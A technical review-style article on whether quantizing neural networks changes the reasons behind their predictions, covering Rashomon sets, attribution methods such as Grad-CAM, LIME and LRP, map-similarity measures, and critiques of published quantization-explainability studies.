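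They also proved that two-layer linear networks with the same outputs can differ in how well they tolerate random errors in their weights. The expected damage grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the output weights. In experiments with nonlinear networks, adding useless neurons or rescaling existing ones left the function unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Rounding errors differ from random noise of a fixed size because the rounding step depends on the largest weight that shares the scale. Still, the proof and the hidden-layer example suggest that we can't tell from a network's outputs alone how well rounding will preserve the reasons behind them.

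To compare the internal computations of networks, researchers have to measure activity inside them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with the same input–output behaviour at a given delay. Signals circulate among the units in one network and pass along a chain in the other. Trials that only set the input and read that output can't tell the networks apart, however many are run. Also recording a single interior unit gives 20-to-1 odds in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

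He and colleagues then trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units encoded the answer so far, they replaced the activations of a few units with those from another sequence and checked whether the output followed the replacement. They had to replace two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

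These counts depend on a cutoff, since a set of units qualifies only if the replacement works more than 90% of the time. A drop from 91% to 89% would raise the count even though the network had barely changed. Using a 95% cutoff, He and colleagues saw the count for one language model go from two components to three and back during the second half of its training, while accuracy held steady. Quantization could have the same effect, so a larger or smaller circuit is weak evidence of a new mechanism unless the success rates changed substantially.

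Whether quantization changes the computation also depends on how finely one describes it. In the strictest sense, rounding always changes it, because nearly every multiplication uses a slightly different number. But reordering the neurons in a layer would also change their positions in the network, and nobody would say that the network's reasons had changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates three levels of description (circuits, representations and interpretations) and gives a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. A claim that quantization changed the computation needs to specify its level of description.

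A claim about a network's reasons also needs evidence from inside the network. Rabbi and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps of EfficientNet-B0 highlighted different areas after quantization, and concluded that INT8 "fundamentally disrupts the model's internal reasoning". These heatmaps are attribution maps, which show how much credit each part of the image gets for the prediction. LIME produces its maps by altering the image and measuring how the output changes, so it can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function. The differences between the heatmaps may well reflect an internal change, but confirming that would take experiments such as He and colleagues' replacement experiments.

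### Reasons in words

A linear classifier cannot output reasons for its predictions, but a developer could add a template that prints the feature with the most credit. For (0, 1, 1), the template would print "feature 2" both before and after INT4 quantization, which would hide the shift in that feature's credit from 60% to 100%.

A language model can write its own explanation, but that text is another output of the network and is not guaranteed to describe how the model chose the label. Rounding could therefore change the explanation but not the label, or change the computation and leave the explanation the same. Two language models that compute the same function would also give the same explanations, so stated reasons cannot reveal a purely internal difference either.

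### A noisy copy or another good model?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a later study of the effect in large machine learning systems. Versions of a model that usually differed only in their random starting weights scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, but their scores varied much more, sometimes ten times as much, on altered inputs such as pixelated images.

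Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the idea into a definition. Choose a reference model, a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate models and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every candidate whose expected loss, a measure of its prediction error, is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}$$

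Models in this set can rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling the feature so that it carries no information about the correct answer, then dividing the loss after scrambling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. In the three-weight classifier, if features 2 and 3 are always equal in the data, any two weights on them that add up to 1.0 give the same loss. The weights could be split 60/40, 100/0 or 0/100, and reliance on feature 3 would range from none to heavy.

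*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls such differences in the features that good models use "decision-basis multiplicity", and distinguishes them from differences in predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types with identical predictions credited different features in more than a third of cases. A quantized model has the same architecture as its original and starts from the same weights, so we can infer little from this figure about how often rounding will change which features are credited.

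If the full-precision model is the reference, a quantized copy that predicts nearly as well meets the condition on loss. But it may not belong to the class $\mathcal{F}$ if its activations are rounded too, because it then contains steps that the original architecture lacks. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) avoids this problem by dropping the fixed class. It defines two models as belonging to the same Rashomon set if they perform similarly on every chosen measure, regardless of how they were produced. By this definition, most quantized models that keep their accuracy belong to the same set as their originals.

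A noisy copy of the original model can still belong to the Rashomon set, because membership depends on how well a model performs, not on how it came to differ from the original. Researchers even use noise to find members of the set, because listing all the good versions of a neural network is infeasible. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) adopts the same method because it takes much less computation than training new models.

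Rounding happens once, and the same altered weights then apply to every input. The errors therefore need not average out over many inputs, as the word "noise" suggests they would. In the INT4 example, feature 2 permanently gains 0.4 and feature 3 loses 0.4.

The INT8 model is well described as a slightly noisy copy of the original, since it splits credit between features 2 and 3 61/39 instead of 60/40. The INT4 model is better described as a different member of the Rashomon set, because it does not use feature 3. Yet on data where features 2 and 3 are equal, the INT4 model reproduces the original's scores exactly, while the INT8 model is off by almost 1%. Choosing the copy whose outputs on this data best match the original's would therefore select the INT4 model, even though its reasons changed more.

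## How are a model's reasons measured and compared?

Researchers who study quantization usually measure reasons as credit. They run an explainer, a procedure that produces an attribution map, on the original and the quantized model with the same image, then compute a similarity score for the two maps. The explainer can miss a real change in the model or show a change that comes from randomness in the explainer itself, and two similarity measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps.

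### Grad-CAM

In a convolutional network, each filter produces a feature map, a small grid of activations that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a single heatmap. It uses that layer because the layer responds to recognisable object parts but still records where they are.

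Grad-CAM first computes the slope of the class's logit, $y^c$, with respect to every activation in the layer. It averages these slopes over each feature map $A^k$, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and turns negative values into zero, because they probably belong to other classes:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

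Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map. Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each, one for wheels and one for road. The logit for "bicycle" rises by 2 for each unit of wheel activation in the bottom left cell and falls by 1 for each unit of road activation in the top left cell. No other cell affects it. Averaging these rates of change over the four cells in each map gives a weight of 0.5 for the wheel map and −0.25 for the road map.

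| Cell | Wheel activation | Road activation | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom right cell gets some credit even though the logit does not depend on it, because the averaging applies the same weight to the whole map. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed that this also happens in realistic networks. They trained a version of VGG in which the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes 87.0% of the time (top-5 accuracy), and Grad-CAM still highlighted areas in the bottom 24%.

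Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. The last layer's grid is 14 × 14 in VGG and 7 × 7 in ResNet-50, so each cell covers a block 16 or 32 pixels wide on a standard 224 × 224 pixel image. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map easily locates a cat but can't show why the network predicted "tiger cat", where the stripes might matter. If quantization made a model rely on a wheel's tyre instead of its spokes, a 7 × 7 map might not change.

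Another limit is that Grad-CAM uses the logit, so its map can change even when the probabilities don't. If rounding added the same road-dependent amount to both logits of a two-class model, the probabilities would stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map for "bicycle" could start to highlight the road.

### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and grey out random combinations of them. They run the classifier on each altered image $z$ and record its probability for the class, $f(z)$. Finally they fit a linear model $g$ that predicts this probability from a list $z'$ of which patches are visible, by minimising

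$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the altered image and the original, $x$, so images with fewer changes count for more. A patch's credit is the weight that $g$ gives it. To keep the explanation readable, LIME normally limits how many patches can have a non-zero weight.

In the earlier bicycle example, the wheels contribute 1.0 to the margin and the frame 0.5. The model's confidence is 0.82 with both visible, 0.73 with only the wheels, 0.62 with only the frame and 0.50 with neither. If all four images count equally, the best linear fit gives the wheels 67% of the credit. But for the same model, the wheels get 73% if the random draw happens to leave out the image with only the frame, and 61% if it leaves out the one with only the wheels.

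An image with 50 superpixels can be masked in about $10^{15}$ ways, so LIME can try only a tiny fraction of them. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this sampling noise because it weights samples by distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME's sources of uncertainty are too large to overlook. Using the same random masks for both models in a comparison removes some of this noise, but the result still depends on which masks were drawn.

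LIME also tests models on photographs with patches greyed out, which are unlike anything in the training set. A quantized model might differ more from its original on these images than on ordinary photographs, and that difference would appear in LIME's results as a change of reasons. Some reasons also cannot be expressed in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which no set of visible or hidden patches can explain.

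### Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients, whose formula appeared above, adds up slopes between a baseline and the image. It scores every pixel, so it can show much finer detail than Grad-CAM. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network and recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit, because the formula multiplies its average slope by its distance from the baseline, which is zero. A bicycle's black tyres would be missing from the map however much the model relied on them.

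Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. In their basic rule, neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to its sum:

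$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is its weight. In the three-weight classifier with a hidden layer, the score for (0, 1, 1) is 1.0, all from the hidden neuron that computes $0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$. That neuron passes 0.3/0.5 of its relevance to feature 2 and 0.2/0.5 to feature 3, the same 60% and 40% as before.

The basic rule breaks down when the contributions to a neuron cancel out, because the denominator is then close to zero. Many versions of LRP avoid this and produce cleaner maps by passing relevance back only through positive contributions. But *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how adding a linear layer can leave a network's function unchanged but make positive-only LRP move nearly all the credit to parts of the image that do not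 affect the output.

### Slopes and rounding

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both rely on gradients, and the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. If a network rounds its activations between the image and the logit, integrated gradients therefore gives every pixel zero credit, even if the image and the baseline produce very different outputs. The proof that the credits add up to the difference between the two outputs requires a continuous function, and rounding makes the output jump.

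Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the explainer takes slopes with respect to pixels or activations, and the weights are already fixed when it runs. Integer software may not provide these slopes, but dequantizing the weights gives an ordinary floating-point network whose slopes are the true slopes of the quantized model. Rabbi and colleagues quantized only the weights, so this applies to their study.

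When activations are rounded, researchers have to explain a simulated copy of the quantized model. Nagel and colleagues describe how to build one by inserting quantizer blocks into a floating-point network. Each block rounds its input to the grid and outputs the result as a floating-point number. This reproduces rounding's effect on the outputs, but the slope of the rounding function is still zero unless the software replaces it. It usually substitutes the straight-through estimator's slope of 1, so the map explains a smoothed version of the quantized model.

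In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) prove that many other replacements lead to almost the same training as this one if the starting weights and learning rate are adjusted to match. That guarantee does not cover attribution maps, which have no learning rate to adjust, so two studies that use different replacements could get different maps from the same quantized model.

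LRP's basic rule uses activations and weights but no slopes, and Bach and colleagues point out that it works even when a neuron's output jumps. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it can run on the integer version that a device uses.

### Comparing two maps

The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely the scores in two maps follow a straight line. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the scores of pixel $i$ in each map and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ the averages, then

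$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \mu_x)(y_i - \mu_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \mu_x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \mu_y)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect reversal. Multiplying a whole map by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves $r$ unchanged.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to compare photographs. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results:

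$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

The first factor compares the average brightness of the two windows. The second compares their patterns, using the windows' variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares only the highest-scoring pixels. Rabbi and colleagues keep the top 20% of pixels in each map, then divide the number in both selections by the number in at least one. Chung, Kim and Choi use Pearson correlation, SSIM and cosine similarity in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*. Cosine similarity is calculated like Pearson correlation, but without subtracting each map's average.

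These measures can give very different values for the same pair of maps. Suppose the original map of a bicycle photograph has scores of 1.0 for the wheels, 0.5 for the frame and 0 for the road. Quantization might halve all three, or it might change them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Treating the three scores as one window and ignoring the small constants gives these results:

| Measure | All scores halved | Frame overtakes wheels |
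|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| IoU of the single top part | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only SSIM changes with the halving, and only when the maps have not been scaled first. If the researcher scales every map so that its largest score is 1, the two SSIM values become 1.00 and 0.50. Scaling makes sense when comparing reasons, because halving does not shift the balance of evidence. A cosine similarity of 0.80 looks reassuring even though the most important part has changed. Maps without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM's, cannot have a cosine below zero, so even unrelated maps tend to score well above zero.

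An IoU is hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. If two selections of 20% are unrelated, they should share 20% of 20%, or 4%, of the image. Together they cover 20% + 20% − 4%, or 36%, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.04}{0.36} \approx 0.11$$

IoU also understates how many top pixels the maps have in common. If they share a fraction $s$ of their top pixels, the intersection is $0.2s$ and the union is $0.4 - 0.2s$. This gives

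$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

Rabbi and colleagues report average IoUs for LIME at INT8 that range from 0.14 to 0.80. The maps share 25% of their top pixels at an IoU of 0.14 and 89% at 0.80, compared with 20% by chance.

Even 0.11 may be too low a benchmark. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and an explainer may rarely highlight plain sky. If the top pixels of both maps always fall in the same half of the image but are otherwise unrelated, they share 8% of the image and together cover 32%, for an IoU of 0.25. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth enlargements of a small grid, so their similarity scores can be higher than LIME's even if the underlying reasons are no more stable.

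### Deletion and insertion

None of these measures shows whether either map is right about its own model. One way to check is to remove the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and see whether the model's confidence falls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, built two tests on this idea, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

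In the bicycle example, deleting the wheels first lowers confidence from 0.82 to 0.62, and deleting the frame then lowers it to 0.50. The area under this curve is 0.64. A map that wrongly ranked the frame first would lower confidence to 0.73 and then 0.50, for an area of 0.69. The difference is small partly because a two-class model may still be 50% confident with no evidence left. With 1,000 classes, confidence can fall almost to zero, so deletion areas can't be compared between the two kinds of model.

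Results also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that revealing an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier predict "balloon". They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because classifiers are good at inferring the content of small blurred patches from their surroundings. Rabbi and colleagues also start insertion from a blurred image, and they use black for deletion. They change the image in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels over 50 steps and always track confidence in the class that the full-precision model predicted.

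*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the deletion test favours maps that pick out a few small regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, in tests of this kind, confidence might drop just because the network has never seen an image with pieces missing. The drop would then be little evidence of the map's quality.

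### Similar maps and faithful maps

Similarity compares two models' maps with each other, whereas faithfulness compares one model's map with that model's behaviour. The three-weight classifier shows that the two measures can disagree. For the input (0, 1, 1), the original model gives features 2 and 3 credits of 0.6 and 0.4, and setting either feature to zero lowers the score by exactly its credit. The INT4 version gives them credits of 1 and 0, which again match the drops in its score. Both maps are completely faithful, but they differ because the models do. An explainer that always split the credit equally would produce identical maps for the two models, so their similarity would be perfect even though both maps were wrong.

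Chung and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean the similarity between the quantized model's map and the original's, a term that is easy to confuse with faithfulness. By their definition, the INT4 map above would lose fidelity because it correctly shows that feature 3 no longer matters.

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They study small changes to the input and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the internal activations or the logits. The same approach would suit quantization.

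Maps that look alike may also differ in how often the label changes when more of the image is shown. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, show the classifier only the highlighted patches of an image, then add a few more patches and check whether the label stays the same. For one image, LIME and another explainer, SHAP, highlighted largely the same patches, but the label stayed the same more often when patches were added to SHAP's selection. In another case, LIME's patches were enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more changed it to "coral reef".

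### Explainers that ignore the weights

Quantization changes a network's weights, so an explainer that hardly depends on the weights will produce similar explanations before and after quantization, even if the network's reasons have changed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. An explanation of what the network has learned should change drastically under this test. Plain slopes and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps throughout, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model.

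In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The maps from guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of an ImageNet classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. SSIM stayed fairly high, as did the rank correlation between the scores' absolute values. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A quantization study that drops the signs before comparing maps could therefore miss a real change.

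Some versions of LRP fail as well. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the version restricted to positive contributions gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. This version multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers at each layer. After many layers, any starting point produces nearly the same pattern, apart from its overall size, so the later layers lose their influence on the map. In networks built from linear layers, max-pooling and the usual zeroing of negative values, the basic LRP rule avoids this problem because it equals the slope times the input. Chung and colleagues found LRP's maps the most stable under 4-bit quantization but did not specify which rule they used, so that stability might come from the explainer.

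Other researchers dispute how much the randomization test proves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that a map of pure noise would pass easily, since two noisy maps have an SSIM close to zero. They also found that randomizing one layer of ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, because some connections bypass the layer, so a map that stays similar may be correct. In their occlusion tests, which resemble deletion, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

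These findings are compatible because an explainer can identify pixels that matter to a trained network even if its output changes little when the network's weights change. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain this combination for LRP and related methods. Such an explainer may be useful for a single model, but it is a poor choice for comparing a network with its quantized copy because it could miss the changes the comparison is meant to find.

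Noise causes the opposite error by making unchanged reasons look different. Two extra comparisons would help detect both errors. Explaining the original model twice with different random seeds shows how similar two maps can be when the model hasn't changed. Comparing the original model with a randomized copy shows how low the score falls without the learned weights. If two LIME runs on the same model correlate at only 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 between the original and quantized models is little evidence that the reasons changed.

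## What happens to the explanations of image classifiers?

The effect of quantization on explanations varies widely between networks. In Rabbi and colleagues' experiment, LIME maps from the 4-bit and full-precision versions of DenseNet161 had a correlation of 0.984, but for EfficientNet-B0 the correlation was 0.109. An earlier experiment on ImageNet also found large changes in EfficientNet-B0's maps, but it found them in a DenseNet's maps too.

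### Five networks, two pairs of classes

Rabbi and colleagues took five pretrained convolutional networks from the software library PyTorch. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet18 adds connections that skip over layers, and DenseNet161 feeds each layer's output to many later ones. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are compact networks that reduce computation by filtering each channel separately. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on 1,250 photographs of pizza and steak, and on 1,000 photographs of Bangladeshi vehicles labelled "bike" or "bicycle". They then used GPFQ to round the weights to INT8 and to INT4, and left the activations in floating point.

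They used Grad-CAM and LIME to explain how all three versions of each network classified the same images. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the full-precision maps, averaged over both image sets.

| Network | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
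| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The networks rank in the same order by SSIM in every column. DenseNet161's explanations barely changed at INT8 or INT4. Those of VGG19 and ResNet18 stayed mostly similar to the originals at INT8 but changed more at INT4. The LIME maps of the two compact networks had already changed drastically at INT8.

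Rabbi and colleagues describe EfficientNet-B0's correlation of 0.228 as a correspondence of under 23%, which overstates the agreement. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, and that share averages only about 7% over the images.

The spread across images also differs between the two explainers. EfficientNet-B0's LIME correlations at INT8 average 0.228 with a standard deviation of 0.128, so the match was poor on most images. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlations average 0.977 with a standard deviation of 0.147, which is surprisingly large for an average so close to 1. Correlations near zero on about one image in forty and near 1 on the rest would give similar figures. Those few could be images whose predicted label changed. The averages do not exclude such images, and Rabbi and colleagues found negative average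 correlations on images that were classified correctly before quantization and incorrectly after it.

Some of the difference between two LIME maps may come from LIME's random sampling. Rabbi and colleagues do not report how closely two LIME runs on the same network agree, but the LIME maps for DenseNet161's two quantized versions, INT8 and INT4, correlated at 0.994, so sampling noise must have been very small for that network. The noise could be larger for EfficientNet-B0, because it depends on how well a linear model fits the network's responses to greyed-out patches.

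DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps changed slightly, and most of the change came from the conversion itself. The INT8 and INT4 maps correlated at 0.995 with each other but at 0.977 and 0.975 with the original model's maps, so going from 8 bits to 4 added little. The LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0's two quantized versions correlated at 0.162 with each other. Either rounding altered the two versions in different ways, or LIME was very noisy on this network.

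### Overlap compared with chance

The compact networks' explanations look worse when measured by top-20% IoU. At INT8, LIME's average IoU was 0.799 for DenseNet161, 0.692 for VGG19, 0.432 for ResNet18, 0.168 for MobileNetV2 and 0.143 for EfficientNet-B0. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11. The maps for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 shared roughly 29% and 25% of their top pixels with the originals, compared with 20% by chance. At INT4 those shares fell to about 25% and 23%. For EfficientNet-B0, the pixels LIME ranked highest before quantization are almost no help in predicting which it ranks highest afterwards.

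At INT4, ResNet18's IoU was 0.235, slightly below the 0.25 that unrelated maps would reach if their top pixels always fell in the same half of the image. But the maps were clearly related, with a correlation of 0.556, so the overall pattern survived better than the selection of top pixels did. The same happened to a lesser degree with VGG19, whose LIME correlation fell from 0.963 at INT8 to 0.831 at INT4, while its IoU fell from 0.692 to 0.439. Someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap would notice more change than the correlation suggests.

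Grad-CAM's overlaps are much higher. Even EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.473 at INT8, so the two maps shared around 64% of their top pixels. Rabbi and colleagues conclude from the gap between the explainers that a network such as MobileNetV2 keeps its broad spatial focus while its finer attributions change. That may be right, but some of the apparent stability probably arises because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. On a 7 × 7 grid, the top 20% of the image is only about ten cells, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar scores. It's hard to tell how much this matters without Grad-CAM maps from a randomized network for comparison.

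### From INT8 to INT4

For each image, Rabbi and colleagues also subtracted the INT4 version's similarity to the original from the INT8 version's. They summarised the differences with Cohen's $d$, which divides the average difference by its standard deviation across images:

| Network | Fall in LIME correlation | $d$ | Fall in Grad-CAM correlation | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
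| VGG19 | 0.132 | 1.91 | 0.024 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18 | 0.269 | 3.12 | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.100 | 0.82 | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.119 | 0.88 | 0.077 | 0.29 |

INT8 came closer to the original in every case. However, $d$ measures how consistent a difference is, so a negligible change can have a larger $d$ than a substantial one. DenseNet161's LIME correlation fell by only 0.003, with a $d$ of 0.45, while MobileNetV2's Grad-CAM correlation fell by 0.063, with a $d$ of 0.26. The drop in ResNet18's LIME correlation was both large and very consistent. Rabbi and colleagues report that its INT8 map was closer to the original on every test image.

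They also report that all the differences are significant at $p < 0.001$. An ordinary t-test could not produce that result for DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps. Even if they had tested all 2,250 images, a $d$ of 0.03 would give a t-value of about 1.4, and that level of significance requires about 3.3. But they used a rank test when the differences were not normally distributed, and a rank test can detect a slight, consistent shift that a t-test would miss because of a few extreme images. The shift would still be too small to matter in practice.

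These effect sizes understate how much quantization changes EfficientNet-B0's explanations. Its LIME $d$ is far below ResNet18's because it had already lost most of its similarity at INT8, which left little for INT4 to remove. The choice between 8 and 4 bits matters most for ResNet18 and VGG19, since DenseNet161 keeps its maps at both precisions and EfficientNet-B0 loses them at both.

### Accuracy and confidence

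The result is most troubling if the networks kept their accuracy, but the evidence that they did is thinner. Rabbi and colleagues mention a marginal loss but don't tabulate any network's accuracy before or after quantization, so readers can't check whether EfficientNet-B0, whose explanations changed the most, also lost the most accuracy. They also don't specify how many weights shared a scale, which determined whether EfficientNet-B0 kept its accuracy in Wu and colleagues' tests.

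Accuracy might well have held up if the activations had stayed in floating point. Krishnan and Sundaresan (2026), in *Impact of quantization on various CNN architectures for bone fracture detection*, quantized several networks that look for fractures in X-rays. EfficientNet-B0 kept its original accuracy of 96.4% with 8-bit weights and activation ranges chosen at runtime, but dropped to 79.6% when those ranges were fixed in advance from calibration data and everything was stored in INT8. MobileNetV2 dropped from 94.9% to 94.3% with the first method and to 89.9% with the second. A deployer who fully quantizes these networks may therefore lose accuracy along with the explanations, in which case an accuracy test would at least reveal a problem.

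Rabbi and colleagues give confidences for one photograph of a bicycle. DenseNet161 and VGG19 stayed at 1.00 in all three versions, and ResNet18 stayed between 0.823 and 0.963. EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at INT8, barely above the 0.5 that separates the two classes. Its logit margin shrank from about 2.5 to 0.16. Its heatmap was concentrated on the bicycle's frame at full precision but spread over a wider area at INT8. Without average confidences for each network, it is unclear how typical this photograph is.

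Rabbi and colleagues tested only two tasks, with two classes each, and no transformers. They recommend extending the work to more classes, more varied images and calibration suited to the task. They also report no repeat training runs. If they trained each network only once per image set, the ranking may partly reflect chance differences in training, and their advice to choose DenseNet161 where explanations matter would need testing on more trained copies.

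### Earlier comparisons on ImageNet

Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin compared four pairs of networks from PyTorch on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment* (2023). Two of the INT8 networks came from PTQ and two from QAT. They used EigenCAM, which makes a map from the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's activations, the single pattern that best accounts for them. They measured the difference between two maps as the root mean squared error (RMSE) of pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255.

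| Network | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | PTQ | 69.76% | 69.49% | 29 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | PTQ | 60.55% | 57.97% | 91 |
| MobileNetV2 | QAT | 71.88% | 71.66% | 80 |
| MobileNetV3 | QAT | 74.04% | 73.00% | 97 |

Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly over the scale would have an RMSE of about 104. By that rough standard, the maps of three of the four networks changed almost completely, while ResNet18's changed much less. The results differ more between the two PTQ networks than between PTQ and QAT, so the table is not evidence that PTQ disturbs maps more than QAT.

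Rogers and colleagues then selected the 5% of images on which each pair of maps differed most. On those 2,500 images, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 64.44% to 63.64% after quantization, and MobileNetV2's fell from 69.21% to 68.93%. Accuracy held up nearly as well as it did on the full set. Rogers and colleagues concluded that quantized networks were probably learning different features, but ResNet18 and ShuffleNetV2 did no learning after quantization, so this cannot be literally true of them.

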